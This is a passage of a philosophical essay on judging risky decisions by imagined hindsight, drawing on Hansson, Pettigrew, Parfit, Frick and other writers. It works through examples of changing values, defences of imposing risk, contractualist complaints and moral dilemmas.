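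Some of the added caution may even be a correction. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that their committee group may have been the one that was wrong, since people may underestimate the probability of things that have not happened yet. Their experiment cannot settle this, because an invented flood has no true probability. But an owner who has never taken the possibility of a fire seriously may well judge its probability more accurately after picturing one.

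### Separating earlier doubts from hindsight

Raising an estimate of a probability after an accident is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey use the example of drawing cards from a pack. Someone who doesn't know what proportion of the cards are red can learn about it from each draw, while someone who knows that the pack is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have no systematic approach to deciding when an outcome is evidence about the earlier probability or the quality of a decision.

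An invented example shows how to separate what a failure teaches from what the chooser could have known. Engineers have a model on which a device fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. They are 90% confident in the model and think there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case the true rate is 1 in 100. Before the device goes into use, the chance that it will fail in the first year is

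0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 917. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the device does fail in the first year, the probability that the model was wrong rises to

(0.1 × 0.01) / 0.00109 = 0.92.

The engineers should then put the annual failure rate at about 1 in 109 (0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.0001).

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of failure in a year |
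|---|---|
| The model alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| The model and the 10% doubt | about 1 in 917 |
| The model, the doubt and a failure in the first year | about 1 in 109 |

The engineers were justified in relying on the estimate of 1 in 917 when they made their decision, but they had no excuse for using the model's figure alone. The rise from 10% to 92% comes from hindsight. It justifies redesigning the device after a failure, but not blaming the engineers for the original design.

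Suppose a backup would cost 1 unit a year and prevent all the harm from a failure, and that a failure would do 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm per year is 0.2 units on the model alone, but 2.2 units once the engineers include their doubt about the model. If they leave out the backup and the device fails, they cannot defend themselves by citing the model's probability of 1 in 10,000. If a failure would do only 500 units of harm, the expected harm per year is about 0.5 units with the doubt included, and 4.6 units when recalculated after a failure. The backup then looks worthwhile in hindsight, although beforehand it cost more than the harm it would prevent on average. The engineers could defend leaving it out, unless they owed the people at risk more protection than an average would justify.

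Engineers who never doubted their model would have believed the figure of 1 in 10,000, but that belief was not justified if one such model in ten turns out to be wrong. They might also have learned more by running 100 copies of the device for a year. If the model was wrong, they would have had about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they had seen none, the probability that the model was wrong would have dropped from 10% to about 4%. Whether they should have run the trial depends on its cost and on what they knew when they decided against it.

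Imagining the failure beforehand should not raise the doubt from 10% to 92%, because nothing has failed. But it may lead the engineers to ask why the model might be wrong, and to remember that nobody has tested the device in freezing weather. They can write that reason down before they decide, and revise the 10% if the reason deserves more weight than they gave it. If imagining the failure gives them no new reason, only a stronger feeling that it was bound to happen, they should keep the 10%.

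## Deciding whose values do the judging

An imagined judge who uses only the evidence available at the time of the decision still needs a standard for what was permissible. People's moral views change, so a chooser who imagines looking back in twenty years could apply either today's values or the ones they expect to hold by then. Hansson has the chooser apply the values they hold while deliberating, so a retrospection estimates how they would judge the decision later if their values had not changed.

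Suppose a young factory owner cares about the workers but has watched older owners grow callous and expects to do the same. That callous owner would look back on a fatal fire and see nothing wrong with having had no alarm. Under Hansson's rule, the young owner can't use this to justify going without an alarm, because the choice has to be defensible by the standards the owner holds now.

### Why Hansson uses present values

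Hansson argues that people are bound only by the values they currently hold. Someone who expects to acquire a value later but does not yet endorse it has no reason to apply it now. He adds that judging by present values is easy in practice, because people find it hard to imagine how they would reason with different moral values.

He treats personal preferences differently, and thinks it is often reasonable to allow for expected changes in them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably wouldn't at ninety, so he has a good reason to keep his money.

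Hansson admits that the line between moral values and preferences is not always clear, and another of Pettigrew's cases is hard to classify. Fernando can commit himself now, irrevocably, to giving 10% of his pension to effective charities. He thinks such giving is important, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. This is a reason to hesitate if it is a change of preference, but he should ignore it if it is a change in his moral values. Fernando may be unable to tell which it is, since most people regard looking after their children as something they both want and ought to do.

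Philosophers also dispute whether only a person's present attitudes can give them reasons. Derek Parfit objected that theories that base all reasons on desires cannot explain why a person's future reasons should have authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly agrees, and thinks future reasons sometimes have this authority. The objection applies less to Hansson than to someone who counts only present desires, because Hansson excludes future moral values but not future preferences.

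### Whether any choice is safe from a changed judge

Bernard Williams objected that Rawls's rule against self-reproach does not account for changes in preference. A person's earlier choices partly shape the later self who looks back on them. Larmore concluded more generally that no decision can be immune to regret.

Pettigrew describes a novelist, Cheragh, who will regret her choice whether or not she writes the book she has had in mind for five years. If she writes it, the work will raise her literary standards and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it, knowing the book would have met them. She can still defend writing the book by her present standards, because by those standards it would be good.

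Hansson's way of avoiding the objection limits his method. He wants decisions to be acceptable in actual retrospection, whatever happens, and people who actually look back will judge by the values they hold by then. Decisions made with his method can therefore be expected to remain acceptable only while values stay roughly constant. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that might face an inquiry next year, but not for planners who bury nuclear waste for 500 years, since their successors may have very different ideas about what one generation owes another.

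### Binding a later self

Parfit's best-known case of changing ideals, which Pettigrew retells, concerns Pyotr, a nineteenth-century Russian count who will inherit vast estates. Pyotr is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can void it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later he has become bourgeois and asks her to void it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. People can normally release others from promises made to them, but he says the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one Anna made the promise to.

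By Pyotr's present values, he should sign. But if present values always justified such commitments, a twenty-year-old could bind themselves for life and dismiss in advance anything they might learn. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, makes a similar objection to *resolute choice*, the view that a person should adopt the plan they now like best and then follow it exactly. On that view, someone who adopted a plan for their whole life could never again act on a new preference.

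Hansson's rule does not go that far, because it applies afresh to each decision. The older Pyotr therefore uses his new values when he considers what to ask of Anna. The two sets of values conflict only when an earlier choice removes a later one. Pyotr also thinks the peasants have a claim to the land, which gives him a reason to bind himself that does not depend on how his earlier and later selves are related. A young man who irrevocably signed away his right to marry would have no such reason.

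Many changes in what people want are too brief to raise this problem. Someone who plans to spend five minutes on social media may want thirty once they have logged on, and wish afterwards that they had stopped at five. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, explains that for the philosopher Michael Bratman, whether someone should stick to a plan after such a shift depends on how they can expect to look back on having carried it out. In this case the person prefers five minutes both beforehand and afterwards, and wants thirty only while logged on.

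### Expecting to learn better

Hansson's reason is weakest when the chooser expects their values to improve. Suppose an owner will spend a day in a hospital burns unit next month and expects to think afterwards that the workers' safety matters more.

When such an expectation concerns an ordinary belief, people should adjust that belief now. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind, called Reflection, in 1984. Harman (2009) discusses a version in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that treats the later self as an expert. On this version, someone who reasonably expects to have a certain degree of belief later, and to be in no worse a position to judge, should have that degree of belief now.

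The owner can apply this to a moral question. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the visit will leave them 90% sure that going without an alarm is wrong, and a 40% chance that it will leave them only 20% sure. Their confidence now should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

An owner who is only 30% sure has failed to use something they already know. Using it is consistent with the present-values rule, provided the owner already wants to be right about what they owe the workers, because the expected change of mind is then evidence about what their own values require. The same change would not be evidence if they expected it to come from a blow to the head. Better still, the owner could visit the burns unit before deciding about the alarm.

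### Why later approval proves little

Harman considers a fourteen-year-old who wonders whether to have a child now. Like Wallace, Harman denies that the girl's later gladness would show that she had chosen well. Harman explains that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. At fourteen the girl does not yet love this child, so she lacks the reason that would later justify her gladness.

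She would also be glad if she waited, because she would then love the child she had later. Perhaps she should choose whatever she would be *more* glad of. Harman replies with the case of Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. Yet Mary would love that child intensely, and her satisfaction at having prudently stopped at four would be much milder, so she would be more glad of the worse decision.

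Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is often good reasoning. Someone who stays in to finish a paper instead of going to a film will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice, so the gladness is a sign that it was. Gladness is not a reliable sign if it would come from misleading evidence, love for someone the choice brought into existence, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

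Pettigrew thinks that such reasoning always makes the wrong comparison. He imagines two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. Only the second menu leaves the diner glad not to have had the other dessert, but the first is obviously better.

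Later approval is even weaker as a defence when the chooser has changed somebody else. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, repeats a supposedly true story about an old French clown who was grateful that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard argues that a person's future attitudes can help justify how we treat them only if we consider the attitudes they would have in all the relevant futures. A son who had grown up with sound legs would presumably be horrified by what his father had considered. Similarly, an owner could not defend a dangerous factory by saying that the workers had got used to it.

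### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences such as becoming a parent *transformative*, because they change core parts of who a person is, including some of their values. Someone who now prefers seeing friends to raising a child may prefer the reverse after becoming a parent. It can seem arbitrary to judge the choice by the earlier values merely because they came first.

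One of the answers Pettigrew reviews is that the underlying values never change. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But it is hard to name a constant aim that would explain both not wanting to be a parent beforehand and wanting to be one afterwards. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed asking which preferences one would prefer to have. But this higher-order preference often changes too, so that parents prefer having a parent's preferences.

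Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times. The value of an option is then a weighted average of the values that those selves would give it. In his example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She dislikes the conformity of police work, but knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. Her past and present selves give police work a value of 2, and the self she would become in the police gives it 18. All her selves who would live with the conservation job give it 6. If w is the weight of her future self, and her past and present selves share the rest, police work is worth

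2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 if w is above 1/4. The table uses two invented sets of weights.

| Past, present and future weights | Police officer | Conservation officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 8.4 | 6 |

The choice therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew would give more weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefited the present one, and less to selves who share few of its memories or values. Giving less weight to selves with very different values makes it harder for Aneri to "sell out" by adopting whatever values her job would satisfy. But Pettigrew concedes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) that these considerations leave "a lot of wiggle room".

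The average can also depend on how finely the chooser divides the future. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a girl called Sophie has a value of 2 and not adopting her has a value of 1. When he divides the future by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and lets the parent's values change when the parent finds out which she is, the value of adopting drops to 0. To fix this, he proposes describing the possible futures in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will care about.

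Averaging is a sensible way to think about a career, but a poor way to decide what is permissible, because the hardened owner's callousness would partly determine how much danger the workers face now. Pettigrew suggests that we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values. However, the young owner would have to use their own present values to identify those selves, and would then be following Hansson's rule again.

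### When a technology changes the values

New technologies can change the values by which people later judge them. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values could change, and complains that people who foresee great changes in technology often assume that values will hardly change. He wants to map the many possibilities, including a world where people see nothing as good except the pleasure of scratching their knees, rather than predict which will come true.

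Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, would consider only *realistic* possibilities for how values may change, meaning those with some positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. This excludes what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. It still allows for large changes, because many have happened before. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, and chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. Since nobody can say how likely each future change is, Hopster recommends starting with those that would make a design harmful, checking that they are realistic, and building the design so that engineers can adapt it.

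This fits well with Hansson's search for the branch in which an option is hardest to defend, and it doesn't require the chooser to adopt anyone's future values. Suppose a city council wants to install cameras that record faces and keep the recordings permanently, and hardly anyone objects. In one branch, people come to care much more about privacy and cannot get their recordings removed. The council can see the problem without sharing their concern if it already believes that people should not be stuck with surveillance they object to. Deleting recordings after a month would be much easier to defend.

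In another branch, people who grew up with the cameras stop caring about privacy and approve of the decision. Their approval is no better a defence than the old clown's gratitude. Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. People may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. Following Howard, the council should also ask what people would think of the cameras if they had grown up without them.

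The council could make the opposite mistake by trying to fix later generations' values in advance. That would bind other people, whereas Pyotr chose to bind only himself. Rini (2015) warns that people who benefit from existing power structures would probably control any technology for shaping moral attitudes, and that future people might rightly resent the influence.

### What each rule costs

Philosophers have not agreed on how expected moral change should affect present decisions. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022) surveys eight possible responses without endorsing any of them. The main candidates for judging options in a retrospection are the agent's present values, their later values, a weighted mixture of the two, and a rule that an option is defensible only if both sets of values permit it. The table applies these candidates to two owners who are considering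 going without an alarm. The first cares about the workers now but expects to become callous, while the second is callous now but expects to come to see that the workers matter.

| Values the judge applies | Owner who expects to harden | Owner who expects to learn better |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Indefensible | Defensible |
| Later | Defensible | Indefensible |
| A weighted mixture | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
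| Only what both permit | Indefensible | Indefensible |

Judging by later values is the worst of these rules because it would let people excuse a choice on the grounds that they expect to stop caring about it. A mixture gives a definite answer only after the chooser has set the weights, and an owner who wants to save money can choose weights that let him do so. Requiring both sets of values to permit an option works well for the two owners because an alarm is cheap enough for even a callous owner to accept. But under this rule Pyotr could neither keep the estates nor give them away if his older self thought it wrong to deprive his children of the land.

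Present values are the best choice if choosers also treat an expected improvement in their moral understanding as evidence. The callous owner who expects to learn better must then take that expectation into account, which changes the verdict in the table. The drawback is that choosers must decide for themselves which changes would be improvements, and may call every unwelcome one a corruption. They can guard against this by asking what would cause the change. Listening to injured workers teaches an owner about danger, but getting used to the profits from a cheap building does not. None of the four rules helps with an owner who is callous now and expects to stay that way.

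## Weighing the defences that can be offered

People with the same values and evidence can still disagree about whether a choice was defensible, because they weigh the arguments for it differently. After an accident, the decision-maker might argue that it was improbable, that the policy saved lives overall, that nobody could be sure of the risk, or that the victim shared in the benefits. Hansson accepts all four arguments, but each works only in some cases.

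### Low probability

Suppose a school is deciding whether to keep an adrenaline injector, which is useful only if someone has a severe allergic reaction. On Hansson's account, the case for such a safeguard is stronger the more likely the branch in which it helps. A head teacher doesn't need an exact probability to see the difference this makes. If a child dies because the school had no injector, a head teacher who knew of several pupils with severe allergies will have almost no defence, while one whose twenty pupils had no known allergies will have a better defence.

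A low probability of harm isn't a defence by itself. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. This suggests a limit below which risks don't count, but the entry adds that nobody has found a credible way to derive one, and that a fixed limit would ignore the benefits of taking the risk. An ambulance driver may reasonably take a greater risk of hitting someone than a person racing a friend may.

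The probability used in a defence also has to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire could destroy all three, so multiplying their separate chances, which gives 1 in a billion, understates the risk that they fail together. If such a fire has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the true risk is at least 100,000 times greater. An owner who relied on the smaller figure would have a poor defence, since anyone could see that the valves were in the same room.

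### Large numbers

Averages are a much better defence when they cover many similar events. In Hansson's seat belt example, 300 deaths a year are expected if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance that a year with optional belts would have no more deaths than one with compulsory belts is less than 1 in 10,000. A government that left belts optional would therefore have to defend about 100 extra deaths every year, and could not attribute them to bad luck.

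Suppose the government is choosing between two designs for a chemical plant. One has a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people, and the other has a 4 in 1,000 chance. The expected deaths are again 300 and 400 a year, but over forty years the safer plant still has about an 11% chance of the accident, against 15% for the other. If the accident happens at the safer plant, the government can't point to 100 lives that its choice saved each year, because in most years nobody would have died at either plant. The lower average is a reason to prefer the safer design, but it doesn't show that building either plant was defensible.

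Even with seat belts, the argument depends on what the policy is for. Hansson assumes that the aim is to reduce total deaths, and notes that people usually object to compulsory belts as paternalistic. The total also doesn't show who dies. Suppose belts save 110 people a year but trap 10 others who would otherwise have escaped. The government can tell the widow of a trapped driver that the law saved 100 lives overall, but a better answer is that the belt reduced her husband's own risk of dying.

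### Uncertainty and moral leeway

Hansson's third argument is that uncertainty usually widens the range of permissible options. In his example, a man buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday can choose between two plays. If he knows which one she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it. If he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to choose the one he prefers himself. Hansson calls this *uncertainty transduction*, because uncertainty about the facts becomes leeway in what morality permits.

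The same applies to uncertain probabilities. Suppose an expert committee estimates that drug A has a 70% chance of curing a patient and drug B an 80% chance, and that the drugs do not otherwise differ. Hansson says there is a good case that the physician must prescribe B if these estimates are well founded, but that she has much more leeway if they are doubtful.

Suppose the doctor prescribes drug A instead of drug B and the patient is not cured. If the estimated cure rates came from large trials, the patient can complain that she knowingly gave up 10 percentage points of his chance of a cure. His complaint is weaker if they came from trials in which only twenty patients took each drug, and 14 recovered on A and 16 on B, because there is then roughly a 1 in 4 chance that A is the better drug.

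Hansson thinks uncertainty weakens the argument for B even if it gives no reason to raise or lower either estimate. This is doubtful. If 70% and 80% are still the best estimates, B still offers the patient the better chance, and a physician with no other reason to choose A should prescribe B. Small trials often do give a reason to move the estimates closer together, since similar drugs tend to work about equally well, and a small advantage is easier to outweigh. Uncertainty therefore leaves more room for other good reasons, such as the husband's own enjoyment of the play or what doctors will learn from a clinical trial. Hansson cites an influential view that doctors may assign patients to treatments at random because nobody knows which is best.

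This argument need not reward ignorance, though it seems to give a physician who never reads the trials more freedom than one who does. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) show why in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, using a case in which a stranger, Teresa, can treat two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. The medicine will give Adam excellent vision and leave Bill with a severe impairment, but as far as Teresa and the children's guardians know, the reverse is equally likely. If Teresa could easily find out at no cost which child would do better and doesn't, she cannot justify her choice to Bill by saying it looked like a good gamble for him.

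The money or time needed to find out matters, as it did for the factory owner who skipped the wiring inspection. The philosopher Johann Frick, discussed in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), thinks one can justify giving a vaccine that will fail some children if a test to identify them would be too expensive. The physician has no such excuse, because reading a published trial takes an hour.

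Uncertainty can also make an option harder to defend. In the Stanford entry's example, an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, and it is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was sound than to take off with a faulty one. If the airline flew anyway and the plane crashed, it could not defend itself by saying that it hadn't been sure about the defect, because that uncertainty was what made flying dangerous.

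### The right against risk and fair exchange

Each of the first three arguments can be made without considering who bears the risk. Hansson thinks this omission is a serious fault in ordinary risk-benefit analysis, which lets one person's gain cancel out another's loss. In everyday morality, I may not inflict even a minor loss on you against your will so that I or someone else can gain more. Hansson extends this principle to risk, saying everyone has a presumptive right not to have others expose them to risks of harm to, for example, their health or property.

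Other considerations must often override this right, or nobody could drive a car or light a stove. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this difficulty the "Paralysis Problem" and argues that it seems fatal to such a right unless someone can say how large a risk has to be before it matters. Hansson avoids the need for a threshold by accepting an exposure if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I accept the risk from your driving, and in return you accept the risk from mine. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, so someone who never travels by car may have to accept the risk from traffic in return for using a smoky wood stove.

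Hansson compares this with the "single owner" test from negligence law, which asks whether an average person would take a precaution if they bore all its costs and received all its benefits. He thinks the test is a useful warning, because something is probably wrong if most people would not run the risk themselves. But he finds it too lax, since some people are more cautious than average, and other people's willingness to run a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on those more cautious people. In the invented factory figures, the alarm costs more than it saves on average, so a person who worked alone in their own building and cared only about averages would not buy it. The test would then let the owner leave the workers without an alarm, even though the owner would keep the money saved while the workers faced the risk of fire.

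Fair exchange can also be too lax if one compares the system with the wrong alternative. The owner might say that the workers are better off with dangerous jobs than with none. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. The workers could have had the same jobs with an alarm, so the owner has no defence.

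### People outside the exchange

Some people bear a risk and get nothing in return. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when debris from an aircraft hits him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a 1 in 1 million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten injuries are to be expected.

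Under Hansson's condition, air travel is not yet acceptable to Jeb. Endörfer stipulates that Jeb has overlooked no benefits, such as medicines that arrive by air, so the alternative is to pay him. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury, the airlines could pay that sum to each of the ten people they injure, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million and have the same expected value for each person.

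Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents. Hypothetical retrospection makes this clear, because the chooser has to imagine saying it to him. Perhaps people under flight paths would prefer the larger payment beforehand, because they dislike risk. Endörfer replies that a big enough advance payment, say $10,000, would still persuade them, and it would still seem wrong to leave an injured person with nothing else. The airlines should therefore promise full compensation, though no such remedy exists for anyone the debris kills.

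Steigleder (2012) argues instead, in *Risk and Rights*, that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. For some risks, a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much. Because this account does not require every exposed person to benefit, it more easily explains why someone may cycle past a pedestrian who gains nothing from bicycles. But someone must judge which freedoms are important enough, and people who want to impose a risk will tend to overrate the importance of their own.

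Future people cannot take part in an exchange of risks, since they can't impose risks on us. They may still benefit from the system, for example by inheriting wealth that nuclear power helped to create. But this would do little to compensate a village whose water is contaminated in 500 years, especially if the wealth went elsewhere. It is also hard to say that the energy policy left the villagers worse off, because such policies affect who meets whom, and so who is born. Under a safer policy, the villagers might never have existed.

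Planners should not accept the defence that the people harmed by a policy would otherwise never have been born, since it would excuse almost any harm to distant generations. They can instead compare how well off the people of that time would be under each policy, whoever they are. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* that when a choice affects who will exist, one should consider both how well each person's life goes in the end and how well it could be expected to go, given that the person exists. A policy that leaves a village with poisoned water can do badly on both counts even if none of the villagers would have existed without it.

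Most people who are exposed to risks have never agreed to them. *Risk Ethics* explains that requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto, so a few objectors could block a factory that everybody needs. Asking what people would agree to in an ideal situation doesn't help much either, because the answer depends on the same disputed values. Hansson's condition avoids both problems by requiring that the system benefit the person, whether or not they consented.

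However, it also has a weakness. Suppose someone would gladly give up cars to live in a town without traffic. If their own preferences determine what is to their advantage, they have a veto again. If a general standard determines it, Hansson is overriding a cautious person's preferences, which was his complaint about the single owner test. A sensible compromise is to use a general standard for things nearly everyone needs, such as transport, and accommodate unusual preferences where this is easy, for example by closing some streets to cars.

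### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists have a similar dispute about what counts as a good answer to someone who has been harmed. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is right if one can justify it to each person. One compares people's complaints individually rather than adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. When the outcome is uncertain, some contractualists assess complaints beforehand and discount them by the improbability of the harm, while others assess them afterwards at full strength.

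Frick's main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. There are three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Death |
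| 3 | 1,000 known children die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

If one assesses complaints afterwards, vaccine 1 is the right choice, because someone will almost certainly die with vaccine 2. Frick assesses them beforehand and chooses vaccine 2. Rüger illustrates this reasoning by valuing a healthy life at 10 and a life with a paralysed leg at 8. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so one can tell every child, including those who die, that it was the best choice for them on the evidence.

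Rüger rejects this argument, despite finding it seductive. Suppose doctors have tested the children and know that vaccine 3 will not work for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased those children's names. Each child now has the same chance as with vaccine 2, so Frick's view permits vaccine 3. Rüger thinks losing the names should make no difference, because the same number of children are doomed.

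He develops the objection with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, where broken glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let Zeta die, only because you cannot see that she is the one in the weak box.

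Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also reject the defence that one did the best one could for each person on the evidence. In their main case, Teresa can give two children either of two medicines. The first will leave both with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The second will give one child excellent vision, worth 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one who does well. The second medicine has a higher expected value for both children (0.825). But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and if she knew which child would do badly, she would choose the first medicine. Since this is true whichever child it is, they argue, she should choose the first medicine now. They allow that the answer may change if having had an equal chance makes the unequal result less unfair.

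Their principle applies only when the same option would be best whatever the facts turned out to be. It does not cover the factory alarm, because the best option there depends on whether there is a fire.

Neither way of assessing complaints is satisfactory if used in every case. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried argues that assessing complaints beforehand usually leads to the same choices as adding up everyone's expected harms and benefits, the method contractualists wanted to avoid. Assessing them afterwards rules out nearly everything, because almost any useful activity will seriously harm someone. Rüger reports that Scanlon, who originally assessed complaints afterwards, has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

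Hypothetical retrospection combines parts of both views. The chooser imagines facing the parents of a child who died, as on the second view, but judges the decision on the evidence available beforehand and may answer by citing the child's chances. A foreseeable death therefore doesn't automatically rule out an option, and the chooser doesn't have to discount a complaint in exact proportion to its probability. Among contractualists, Suikkanen comes closest to this position in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, by counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under. Hansson's fair exchange condition is nearer to Frick's view, since a system of risk-taking that kills someone can work to their advantage only when judged by their prospects beforehand.

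Hansson's ban on hindsight does not settle the dispute. Zeta cannot blame you for not knowing that she was in the weak box. But you knew that someone was in it, that this person would die, and that the others faced only disfigurement. Zeta can complain about that without hindsight, just as the worse-off child can complain to Teresa.

Vaccine 2 still seems much easier to defend than letting the villain fire at the weak box. A parent might well accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to save a child from certain paralysis, but few people would accept a 1 in 26 risk of death to avoid being scarred, whatever values Rüger assigns to the outcomes. Vaccine 3 after the computer fault is a harder case, with the same odds as vaccine 2. Someone who thinks the doomed children have a stronger complaint than the unlucky ones must explain why, since nobody could have known beforehand which children were in either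 group.

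## Choosing when no option is defensible in every future

Sometimes every option leaves someone with a complaint that the chooser cannot answer. Hansson expects this mainly in high-stakes conflicts. A precaution strong enough to satisfy people after an accident may cost so much that the chooser can't defend it in the more likely futures where no accident happens.

Suppose engineers find a crack in a dam above a hospital with 200 patients. They estimate a 1% chance that the dam will break before they can repair it, and if it breaks, everyone in the building will die. Ten patients are in intensive care, and each has a 20% chance of dying if the hospital moves them. The hospital has too few nurses to run two sites, so the manager must move everyone or no one.

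If everyone stays and the dam breaks, the victims' families can say that the manager knew about the crack. If everyone moves and the dam holds, about two intensive care patients will probably have died. Their families can say that the manager raised those patients' risk of death from 1% to 20% to spare other people a risk of 1%. Both options have an expected loss of two deaths, so comparing expected deaths does not favor either one.

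Hansson also says the main rule may fail because, after a serious accident that we thought very improbable, we are almost sure to learn something and can rarely say that we should have done nothing differently. This reason is less convincing, because his own ban on hindsight excludes anything that only the accident could have taught us. Some apparent failures of the main rule therefore come only from hindsight, and others from considering too few options. If the manager could borrow nurses from another hospital, they could move everyone except the intensive care patients, which would be much easier to defend.

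### Moral dilemmas

Hansson treats the remaining cases as a generalised form of moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This is not a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm is clearly more important than returning the weapon on time. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. She owes the same duty to each child, so neither duty can override the other.

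Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no room for genuine dilemmas. One argument for their view applies two principles to the case of Sophie, who can save only one of her two children. The first is that if she ought to save each child, she ought to save both. The second is that if she ought to save both, she must be able to. Anyone who accepts both principles has to deny that she faces a dilemma, perhaps by saying that she is only required to save one child or the other. Some philosophers think logic may exclude dilemmas in which two acts are both obligatory, but not those in which every available act is forbidden. Hansson's cases are of the second kind, since he supposes that no option is acceptable in all branches.

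Hansson assumes "at least for the sake of argument" that there are such dilemmas, but his rule for them does not depend on that assumption. A manager who denies that dilemmas exist still has to find the least bad option, and differs from Hansson only in calling that option permissible.

People can also get into a dilemma through their own fault. If the manager ignored a warning about the dam last year, retrospection would show that the earlier decision was wrong. But the patients are still below the dam, and the manager still needs to know what to do about them.

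### The fallback rule

Hansson's advice for dilemmas in general, which he defended in *But what should I do?* (1999), is to choose an option that is not morally inferior to any other. His fallback rule applies this to branches. Let f(a, v) be how badly option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, with 0 meaning that it does not violate them at all. There is a dilemma if and only if every option a has some viewpoint v for which f(a, v) > 0. The chooser should then take an option a such that, for every option a′,

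max f(a, v) ≤ max f(a′, v),

where each maximum covers all the viewpoints that can follow the option in question. In words, the chooser finds the worst violation that each option could involve and takes an option for which it is smallest. The formula covers the main rule as well, because an option that is defensible everywhere has a maximum of 0, and no other option can have a lower one.

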